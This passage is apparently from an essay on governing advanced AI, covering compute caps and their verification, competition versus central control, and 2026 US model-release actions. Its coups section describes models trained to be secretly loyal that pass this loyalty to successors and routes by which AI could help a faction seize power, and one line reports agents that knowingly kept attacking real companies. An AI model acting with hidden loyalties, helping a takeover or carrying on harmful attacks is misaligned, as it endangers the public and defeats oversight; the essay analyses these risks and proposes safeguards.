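A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing anything, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This technique, called distillation, usually takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. A limit on training frontier models would therefore slow progress at the frontier but do little to stop competitors from catching up.

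More efficient training would also weaken a fixed cap such as Aguirre's over time. Suppose a treaty caps training at one-hundredth of the computing power used in today's largest run. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, developers could match today's best model under the cap in about six and a half years. If methods improved two to three times as fast, as Cotra thinks Anthropic's recently have, it would take between two and three and a half years. The actual times would probably be longer, because researchers need chips for experiments and a cap would probably slow their work too. Still, these figures suggest that a cap would delay developers by years rather than decades.

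### Checking a limit on AI

Verification is the negotiators' term for checking that everyone keeps an agreement. Researchers have proposed many methods over the past two years, and they agree more on what inspectors would need to know than on how to find it out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into finding the computers, confirming that known computers aren't doing a large training run, and confirming that the results of safety tests are genuine. It uses computing power as a stand-in for danger. Under its ideal approach, inspectors would check whether a model is safe, but the science of AI safety is too immature for them to know what to look for. An AI Manhattan Project would have the same problem.

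Some simpler methods already exist. Cloud companies record how customers use their chips, and software can often recognise training from these records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this works when customers cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise training as something else. It also works less well when a developer splits training across several providers. Some stronger methods would require new chip features that would take years to develop.

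New chips also raise a problem of trust. If an American company designs the monitoring device, China may suspect a back door, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid this by leaving the chips alone and recording the traffic on the line that connects a data centre to the outside world. The fingerprint in the title is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The recorded traffic is only raw evidence, which inspectors would still have to use to check whether the computers had done what their owner declared.

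One way to check an AI operator's work is to repeat a sample of it on other computers and compare the results. But the same model can give slightly different results on the same task, so an honest operator might appear to be cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out options for dealing with this, along with ways to detect tampered chips and protect whistleblowers from their own governments. It arranges the methods in six layers, so that one layer can catch cheating that another misses, and notes that researchers still know little about how to combine them without creating new weaknesses.

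*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing agreements, which overlap less than one might expect. Four include monitoring on the chips themselves, four would require an authority to approve training in advance, and only two would require providers of computing power to identify their customers. The paper's own system centers on moving chips into monitored facilities. That would make inspection much easier, since inspectors wouldn't have to search every university and business for stray chips. But it would be hard to accept for any country that distrusts the inspectors, because a rival would know where all its most valuable computers were.

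Politicians have started to take an interest, but not yet in inspections. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In November, researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere published a joint paper on the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries and argues that verification could widen the range of risks they can work on together, while acknowledging its limits.

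Four days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in major military decisions. Neither government explained how this would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an inspector can't tell from outside whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or just followed it. A cap on the largest training runs would be much easier to verify, since the chips and power stations they use are already visible.

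## What open competition would do to human rights and dignity

A government that could limit AI might still leave it to competing companies. Many liberals would welcome that because they think competition protects human rights as well as creating wealth.

### Rivals, exits and growth

When property is spread among many owners, no single owner controls everything a person needs. Milton Friedman illustrated this in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) with the Hollywood blacklist. In 1947 the film studios agreed not to employ known communists, but producers who wanted good scripts kept buying them from blacklisted writers, who used false names. One of them, Dalton Trumbo, won an Oscar in 1957 as "Robert Rich". The blacklist did real damage, but some of its victims could still earn a living because producers wanted to profit from their scripts.

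Competition between AI companies could protect people by giving them a choice of models. If one company's model refuses to help a dissident, or reports what she asks it, she can switch to another, which she couldn't do if there were only one supplier.

Competition also helps pay for rights that require money, such as schooling and medical care. The share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to less than a tenth in 2019, partly because China and India gave markets a larger role. Even *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays about the dangers of automation, accepts much of the liberal account. It argues that states came to care more about freedom and education partly because free and educated people made them richer and stronger, so people did not have to rely on their rulers' kindness.

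But the freedom to leave helps only people who have something to offer elsewhere. Trumbo could get around the blacklist because producers wanted his scripts. If machines had written better scripts for less money, he would still have been free to look for another buyer, but he wouldn't have found one.

### Pueyo's thought experiment

Pueyo (2018), an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that competition could leave people destitute even if engineers solved the technical side of alignment, so that superintelligent machines reliably pursued the goals of the firms that use them. He assumes that governments see their main job as supporting markets and otherwise don't intervene. He argues that competition would then decide which firms survived, and the survivors would have no use for people.

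His model starts from the earnings that all the firms in an economy keep for themselves over a period:

*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

- *RE* is retained earnings, the money firms have left to grow with.
- *F* is output, which depends on natural resources, labour, capital and the state of the environment.
- *L* is labour and *w* is the wage, so *wL* is the total paid to workers.
- *K* is capital, including intelligent machines. *i* is the rate firms pay to the households that own or lend it, as dividends or interest, and *δ* is depreciation, the rate at which it loses value.
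- *g* is the tax firms pay to governments, minus anything governments pay them.

Firms rely heavily on retained earnings to grow. Those that retain more grow faster and gradually make up more of the economy, even if nobody intends it, much as natural selection spreads a useful trait. Everything the equation subtracts from output slows a firm's growth, so firms that find ways to pay less of it have an advantage.

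Pueyo expects wages to fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work, or to zero if they can't compete with machines. He thinks people might be able to compete, because machines may need scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of common elements. Payments to owners could fall to zero, but governments would negotiate taxes with firms and go on providing surveillance and policing, so *g* might shrink without disappearing.

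In the table's invented example, three firms each start with 100 units of capital and an output of 40 units a year. The second and third have replaced their workers with machines, which raises depreciation, and the third also pays its owners nothing. Each firm reinvests what it retains, and its output and costs grow in proportion to its capital.

| | Pays workers and owners | Pays only owners | Pays neither |
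|---|---|---|---|
| Output (*F*) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wages (*wL*) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments to owners (*iK*) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Depreciation (*δK*) | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Taxes (*g*) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Retained earnings (*RE*) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Share of all capital after 20 years | 4.6% | 28.5% | 66.8% |
| Share of all capital after 40 years | 0.4% | 15.4% | 84.2% |

The firm that employs people never makes a loss. It grows by 5% a year, and its total wages rise from 15 to about 40 over the first 20 years. It becomes insignificant only because the other firms grow faster.

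Bostrom argued that in an astronomically rich economy, even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that this depends on what happens to prices. In the example, total capital grows about nineteenfold in 20 years. If land prices rose as fast, the first firm's wages would buy only about a seventh as much land as they did at the start. People might have almost unlimited entertainment and still be unable to afford food or rent.

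### Whether the rich would be safe

Pueyo thinks even the owners of the machines would eventually lose out. Machines would replace senior managers for the same reasons as other staff. Owners are useful to an economy because they decide where capital should go. Automated systems already accounted for half to two-thirds of US share trading when he wrote, and once machines make those decisions better than owners do, a firm that pays owners is at a disadvantage. Pueyo compares such owners to parasites on a more capable host. Parasites in nature make up for high death rates by breeding quickly, which shareholders can't do.

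I'd expect the law to matter more here than biology does.

Ownership is a legal right that doesn't lapse when the owner stops being useful, and shareholders can dismiss a board that refuses to pay them. Charitable foundations own Rolex and most of Bosch, and neither company has driven rivals owned by ordinary shareholders out of business. An owner can leave profits in a firm for decades and remain rich, as long as she keeps the right to take them out.

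The result also depends on several other assumptions. Firms today can raise money by borrowing or selling shares, but investors expect a return, which favours firms that pay their owners. Pueyo's firms also have to keep growing after most human customers have run out of money. He suggests they could do this by selling to one another, with factories buying machines to build more factories.

The model's most important assumption is the absence of government. If the law made every firm in the table pay 5 units to households, the third firm would keep 15 and would no longer outgrow the second. Pueyo doubts that governments could impose such rules, because they compete for business in a global market and would depend more and more on the firms' technology. He wants economies to stop pursuing growth altogether, and suggests publicly scoring firms on their social and environmental performance to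 help customers and governments choose between them. His model better supports the more modest conclusion that machines that do exactly what their owners want can still harm people if the rules of competition reward it.

### The protection that comes from being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming a superintelligence or a government that refuses to intervene. They argue that people keep institutions working in their interest explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and implicitly, because institutions need their labour and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. Companies need customers, most of whom get their money from work.

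AI could weaken both kinds of influence through a series of reasonable decisions, even if no machine seeks power. A company that waits for a person to approve each investment loses business to one that lets a machine decide. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate. Strikes lose their force once a machine can do the strikers' work.

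Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence over the economy and the state, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could easily look like success, with rising output, less crime and better public services.

Drago and Laine call the effect on governments and companies the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that depends on oil revenue gains little from educating its people, and one that depended on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

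But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that credible threats of revolt had pushed rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to share the wealth. Automated surveillance and weapons could make such threats much less credible.

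Norway has done better still. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, and it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. Its example is encouraging for countries that already have both, but other countries can't acquire them quickly.

Pensioners are a difficult case for the theory. Most do no paid work, yet rich democracies on average spend more public money on pensions than on schools. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people support them partly because they expect to grow old themselves. This suggests that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers whose taxes and cooperation the state still needs, and no democracy has yet had to function without them.

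*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If Thorstad is right that progress will slow, machines might take over many jobs without making most people unnecessary. People would then keep some bargaining power, though that would be little comfort to those who lost their jobs.

### What the labour figures show

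Workers are already getting a smaller share of American income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing the country's output. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

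A separate measure of labour's share, which covers non-farm businesses, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since records began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). But most of the fall came before generative AI. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, attributes the fall to globalisation and weaker unions as well as automation.

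A smaller share of GDP for workers doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the second-quarter record low to output growing faster than wages. If output rose by 10% while labour's share fell from 54% to 52.8%, total pay would still rise by about 7.6%, so workers would be disempowered only in relative terms, if at all.

The evidence on layoffs is also mixed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Another firm's count of announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, then fell to 1,265 in October.

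Goldman's count leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring, which is how Drago and Laine expect automation to begin. It may also include companies that blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In June the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month. In August it described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Young technology workers are among those affected.

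AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should be rising very quickly, but it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

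None of these figures measures whether governments or companies have become less willing to respect people's rights. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct indicators, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much of the economy's income goes to AI, counted separately from labour and other capital. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. By that test, rich democracies were still far from the intelligence curse.

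### Four rights at risk

Human dignity, as the law defines it, doesn't depend on being useful. People who lost every job to machines would keep the same rights, but they might find it much harder to make anyone respect those rights.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to work and to choose that work freely. It doesn't entitle anyone to a particular job, so a company can automate without violating it. But widespread automation could leave people with no jobs to choose from. Drago and Laine expect companies to cut junior hiring first and then replace people layer by layer, up to the executives. Someone who never gets a junior job can't gain the experience needed for a senior one. The law can also unintentionally favour machines, since an employer has to pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and meet safety standards for a person but not for an AI.

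The right to an adequate standard of living covers food, clothing, housing and medical care. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has guessed that there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045. Comparative advantage, which economists sometimes cite in reply, means there will always be some paid work for people, because even machines that are better at everything can't do everything at once, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because feeding most of them cost more than their work was worth.

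Competition can reduce privacy even when nobody is forced to give it up. Suppose a health insurer offers a discount to customers who let an AI monitor them all day. The healthiest customers accept, which leaves a less healthy group paying the full price. The insurer then raises that price, and more people accept monitoring. Eventually, refusing makes people look ill and costs more than most can afford. Pueyo expects companies to use what they learn to manipulate people's emotions, and AI companions would give them an unusually intimate way to do it.

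The right to political participation includes voting in genuine elections. Companies that earned most of a country's income could spend far more than its citizens on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that officials will rely on AI to draft and interpret laws until voters and even politicians can't understand them. Elections might still be held but decide very little. A government that no longer needed its citizens could also abuse them more easily, whether or not it owned the machines.

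### Sharing the proceeds

A surprisingly low tax rate could fund cash payments that protect living standards. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 50. Later it produces 300, but workers receive only 30. A tax of about 7.5% on the other 270 would bring people's income back to 50. The rate would have to be higher if housing and energy had become much more expensive, but there would be plenty of income to tax.

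Redistribution would be harder politically. Drago and Laine expect states to tax AI companies more as those companies grow, but warn that a state that spent the money on a basic income could fall behind its rivals. They also think states would struggle to extend a basic income to foreigners. A country with no AI industry could lose its wages without gaining anything to tax. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution makes people dependent on the state. That dependence gives the government power over its citizens, who have some power over it when it relies on taxes from their work.

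Broad ownership of capital would give people an income that is theirs by right. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, recently between about $1,000 and $2,000 each. A similar fund could hold shares in AI companies, and its shareholder votes would give the public some influence over them. Ownership may not stay broad, however, if people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people sold theirs for a little cash, and a small group soon owned much of the economy. A fund that doesn't let citizens sell their shares in it avoids that problem, though somebody has to manage it, and a government could raid it.

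Pueyo's selection argument applies here too, because companies that pay into a fund grow more slowly than those that don't. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage within one country. Removing it between countries requires the same sort of agreement as a limit on AI development.

Neither a basic income nor a dividend restores the right to work. Many people would gladly give up their jobs for a secure income, but others value work for the skill, companionship or standing it gives them. Payments also do little to protect privacy. They may help people take part in politics by giving them time and security, as long as the government can't cut off the payments to punish its critics.

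### An agent for everyone

In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) prefer to keep people economically useful. They borrow Hayek's argument about local knowledge to propose AI that each person trains on what they know and that acts on their behalf. In their example, a very intelligent corporation could miss the demand for a coffee shop that a resident keeps hearing about from neighbours, while the resident could act on it with a capable agent. People would remain owners and traders in the AI economy and wouldn't have to live on payments from it.

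The essay comes from people with a commercial interest in the idea. It announces their plans to build such models and invites readers to join them. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) introduces Drago as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, a company working on private AI.

Personal agents could help people defend their rights by reading an employment contract, challenging a refused benefit or explaining a proposed law. Today, only people who can afford a lawyer get this done properly. But an agent has to record what its owner knows in order to learn it, and whoever runs the agent may be able to copy the record. Knowing that the neighbours want a coffee shop, for example, is worth much less to the owner once a large chain knows it too. A rich person could also run a thousand agents against a poor person's one. Personal agents would help most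 if everyone had a good one and nobody else could read what it recorded.

They would also depend on the few companies that make the underlying models. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised this problem in a 2023 Project Syndicate article. He accepts Hayek's case for decentralisation, but points out that large technology companies themselves centralise information. Control of data makes it hard for competitors to enter the market, and a large share of humanity could get its information from the same model. He concludes that people who value decentralisation may now have to embrace regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed.

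Acemoglu named Google and Microsoft as the leaders, and the market has since become more open than he feared. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google at the frontier, and anyone can download capable models from several other companies. Still, a choice of suppliers protects people only if they can realistically switch. An agent that has spent five years learning someone's work, health and finances would be very hard to leave. Governments could require companies to let customers move everything the agent has learned about them to a rival and delete the original, just as many countries already require phone companies to let customers keep their numbers.

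## What central control would do to human rights and dignity

A central project would leave its customers with no rival to switch to. Even a government that only limited AI would need considerable power over the people who build and use it.

### A plan nobody agreed on

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that planning a whole economy would destroy freedom even if the planners meant well. He considered there whether people could ever agree on what the plan is for, and took up what planners can know in an essay published a year later.

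Anyone who plans everything centrally has to weigh people's needs against each other. They must decide whether a load of cement goes to a hospital or a housing estate, and whether a village needs a bus more than a city needs a concert hall. Hayek thought this would require a complete ethical code that ranked every need of every person. No such code exists, and people in a free society have never needed one, because they make most of these choices separately.

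People who disagree about goals might still agree that there should be a plan. Hayek compared them to a group who commit to a journey before agreeing where to go. Suppose a parliament with three equal parties must decide how to use a nationalised superintelligence. One party would use it mainly for medicine, another for defence and the third for raising wages. All three want a plan, but each would rather have no plan than a rival's, so any party's plan would lose to having no plan by two votes to one.

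Voters lose patience with a parliament that can't agree on an aim and call for experts to take over. Hayek didn't mind a parliament leaving the details to experts once it had agreed on the aim, but without that agreement the experts have to impose their own ranking of aims. Voters can then choose who holds power but have little control over how it is used.

Power over the economy is also power over the rest of life, since people need money and materials for almost anything they want to do. In a market, a person refused by one seller can try another. Hayek called an authority that directed the whole economy "the most powerful monopolist conceivable". He argued that it would control entry to each occupation and sort people into a few standard types to keep its job manageable. He concluded that the individual would become "a mere means", which is close to the opposite of human dignity.

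Large governments have turned out better than Hayek feared. He noted that German authorities controlled the use of 53% of national income in 1928, and thought this gave them indirect control of almost everything. French public spending has exceeded half of national output for about thirty years, and the French can still change jobs, read foreign newspapers and vote their government out. The comparison isn't exact, because much of that money goes to pensioners and others who spend it as they like. But the French example suggests that how much a state spends matters less than whether it decides how people live.

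### Whether a narrow aim escapes the argument

Supporters of a limit on AI can use Hayek's own text to answer his case against planning. He wrote that a general has a single goal, while an economic planner has to balance many. He also accepted common action wherever people agree, and thought they agree most easily on things that serve many purposes. Survival is an obvious example, since a monk and a stockbroker want very different lives but a superintelligence that killed everyone would end both. A law that only prevented an unsafe superintelligence wouldn't have to rank their wishes.

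However, it would have to define "unsafe". Hayek pointed out that a country could end road deaths by abolishing cars, and that people accept some danger for the sake of comfort. A rule that tolerated a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would allow models that a one-in-a-million rule would forbid, and the stricter rule might delay a cure by years. People will disagree about how much risk to allow. Still, they would be choosing among a few options, and Hayek thought majorities could make that kind of choice.

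A bigger problem is that a narrow aim doesn't limit the means used to pursue it. Generals with a single goal have seized houses, censored letters and shot deserters. If preventing superintelligence outweighed everything else, an official could justify reading anyone's messages. Hayek warned that power can be arbitrary even when a majority grants it, and that only limits on power prevent this. A law against superintelligence would therefore have to restrict what inspectors may do as well as state their purpose.

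Control of computing power could also reach further than anyone intended. Hayek pointed out that few people object when a state takes over dealings in foreign currency, but they then need official approval to travel or buy foreign books. If most work came to depend on AI, an office that decided who could run a large model would have similar power over scientists, newspapers and businesses. A cap that applies to everybody gives officials much less of this power than a system of individual permits.

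Hayek's argument applies fully to a central project that builds a superintelligence. Somebody would have to choose the machine's values, and if it ran much of the economy, those values would determine who got what. The designers would be writing the complete ethical code that Hayek thought nobody had. They could avoid some of this by building a machine that enforced a few background rules and left other choices to individuals, but nobody outside the project could force them to.

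### When a ruler no longer needs people

Even Hayek's planner needs clerks and police to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

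*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the protection that comes from people being able to refuse orders. Each machine that flies a drone, drafts a decree or reads intercepted mail replaces a person who might have refused. Unlike gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone intending it, a coup would involve a small group taking power on purpose.

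Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make this easier. An institution might replace its staff with AI that obeys whoever is at the top. A developer might train a model to be secretly loyal to someone, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people might have AI far better than anyone else's, which would give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff.

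The report describes several routes to power. A faction could take control of the armed forces once machines did enough of the fighting. A group without an army could try to build one, if AI and robots let it expand its industry quickly enough. An elected leader could appear to act legally while using AI to weaken courts, the press and the opposition. Company executives could attempt some of this too, so leaving AI to the market wouldn't remove the danger.

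The proposed safeguards would mostly make a coup depend on other people's cooperation again. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders would search the models for hidden loyalties. Several independent bodies would have access to the most powerful systems, so that a legislature could use AI as good as the president's. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and keep any single official from commanding enough of it to seize power. The proposal is to avoid a central project unless other risks make one necessary, and then to design it to resist coups from the start.

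Teaching machines to refuse illegal orders is the hardest of these. A soldier who disobeys an illegal order relies on his own judgement, but alignment researchers mostly want machines that people can overrule. A military AI that misread the constitution might disobey a lawful government during a real coup. A machine in doubt would probably be safer if it stopped and referred the order to people in different branches of government, though an army can't stop for long in a war.

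The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July isn't encouraging either, since most of those that knew they were attacking real companies carried on. The agents weren't serving a plotter, but they showed less of the independence the safeguard requires than the KGB officers did.

This argument rests on scenarios. No one has staged such a coup, and armies in 2026 still consist mainly of people. But the argument bears directly on planning, because a central project would by policy give a few people exclusive access to the best AI.

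### How closely inspectors would have to look

A worldwide limit on AI would need some surveillance, and how much depends on how small a dangerous project can be.

| What the authority watches | What it learns | Rights most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Power use, numbers of chips, and whether a big training run is under way | Property, but hardly anyone's private life |
| Sales of advanced chips | Who owns the chips and where they are | Property, and some privacy for small businesses |
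| Customers of cloud companies | Who rents computing power, and for what kind of work | Privacy, especially for journalists, lawyers and dissidents |
| Researchers | Who is looking for cheaper training methods, and what they publish | Freedom of expression and scientific research |
| Individuals | What people do on their own computers, and with whom | Privacy, association and the presumption of innocence |

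International inspectors have checked nuclear sites for decades without reading anyone's mail, and inspections of large data centres could work much the same way. Human rights law lets a state interfere with privacy if a law provides for it and the interference is necessary and proportionate. Counting chips should pass that test easily if the danger is real. Monitoring cloud customers might pass if inspectors needed a warrant to see more than a customer's identity and the scale of the work.

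As training gets cheaper, inspectors would probably have to work their way down the table. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that cheap further training can give a finished model new abilities without crossing a computing-power threshold. A two-year limit might only ever require visits to data centres, but a fifty-year limit would probably either require inspecting private computers or stop working. On human rights grounds, this favours a temporary limit over a permanent one, even if both begin with identical inspections.

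Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, describes the extreme case. He thinks Goertzel's AI Nanny would be too intelligent to control easily, so he would use narrow AI, which does particular tasks well, to run a global surveillance state. His "AI police" would predict who might build an unauthorised AGI and stop them in advance. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, then extend its control to anyone who might be dangerous. Turchin presents this as a temporary measure and points out that China already has a more limited system for preventing ordinary crime.

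Until recently, cost alone would have ruled out surveillance of the whole world. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million. At the same ratio, watching everyone in the world would require 45 million officers. Software could do most of the reading and listening for far less money.

Predicting who will commit a rare crime also produces many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 people worldwide are secretly building a forbidden AI, and a system catches 99% of them while wrongly accusing 0.1% of everyone else. It would find 990 of the builders and accuse about eight million innocent people, so roughly one accusation in 8,000 would be right. Human investigators could check each case before anyone was arrested, but they would have to investigate about eight million people.

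Most people would also live under police who answer to a foreign government they couldn't vote out. Whoever commanded the AI police would have an obedient machine force, which would make a coup easier.

Turchin's defenders could reply that everyone's right to life is at stake. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the two 1966 treaties, does let states suspend some rights, including privacy, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. But it allows only what the situation strictly requires. If inspecting data centres would be enough, watching individuals fails that test. It would also be hard to keep calling the situation an emergency after several decades.

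### How the United States used its discretion

In 2026 the US government controlled the release of several advanced models mainly through private requests and one secret order, without anything like this surveillance.

*Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, concerns AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order disclaims mandatory licensing and gives nobody rights they can enforce in court.

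Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump's AI executive order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a date by which anyone else must get the model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order leaves out privacy and civil liberties and doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

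Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it could also compel a company to act. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company disabled both models for everybody.

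The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in playing down the danger. The government may have known something worse, but it published neither the order nor its reasons.

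It didn't publish the legal basis either. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 law. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used this power fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

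MeriTalk reports that the government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on June 27 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That is a much vaguer standard than making a model do what people intend.

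OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad release in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Nobody can prove why OpenAI agreed, but ignoring that example would have been reckless.

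The Trump administration finished its voluntary AI review framework around August 1 and kept it secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

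In a letter on October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records that officials had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself. Another was a draft executive order, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority. The other 28 were messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access. The government's grounds for refusing included "grave damage to national security" and the confidentiality of customer lists.

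### Rules, reasons and appeal

Lawyers ordinarily expect a government that restricts people to publish its rules, explain its decisions and let someone independent review those decisions. Hayek valued known rules because they let people make plans without fear that the state will deliberately frustrate them. Both the framework and the June order do badly by these standards.

| Standard | Voluntary framework | June withdrawal |
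|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Secret test, unpublished framework | No public standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawal |
| Reasons | The executive order doesn't require any | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days' government access, but no date for general release | None made public, though it lasted 19 days |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights under the executive order | Very limited under export control law |

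There is a good case for keeping part of the test secret, since an attacker could use the published details to learn which weaknesses the government can detect. But De Mooy points out that American export rules have for decades specified publicly the encryption strength or hardware performance that triggers a review, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could similarly publish the kinds of ability that make a model "covered", the deadlines and the grounds for refusal.

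She would also let a developer release its model once the review period ended, unless the government gave reasons and named a law that allowed it to keep restricting the model. That default is sensible when people can repair the worst effects of a model, but it would be a poor one for a model that might escape control, because an official who missed the deadline could allow a catastrophe. Either default is compatible with the rule of law, as long as everyone knows which one applies.

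A way to appeal is harder to arrange. If Commerce used the 2018 law, Anthropic couldn't have challenged the order under the statute companies normally use against federal agencies, because Congress exempted export control decisions from it. The company could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional.

Courts did restrain the government in another dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that the judge considered the label retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration. The ruling shows that American courts can reject a claim of national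 security, though it doesn't show that the June order was unlawful. It also came about six months after the label, whereas the June order was over in less than three weeks, and a developer may have replaced a model before a judge can rule.

Ordinary people have more at stake than the companies do. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly names one political party a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration could withhold approval until a company changed what its model would say. Neither group has shown that such abuse happened in 2026, but secrecy would make it very hard to detect.

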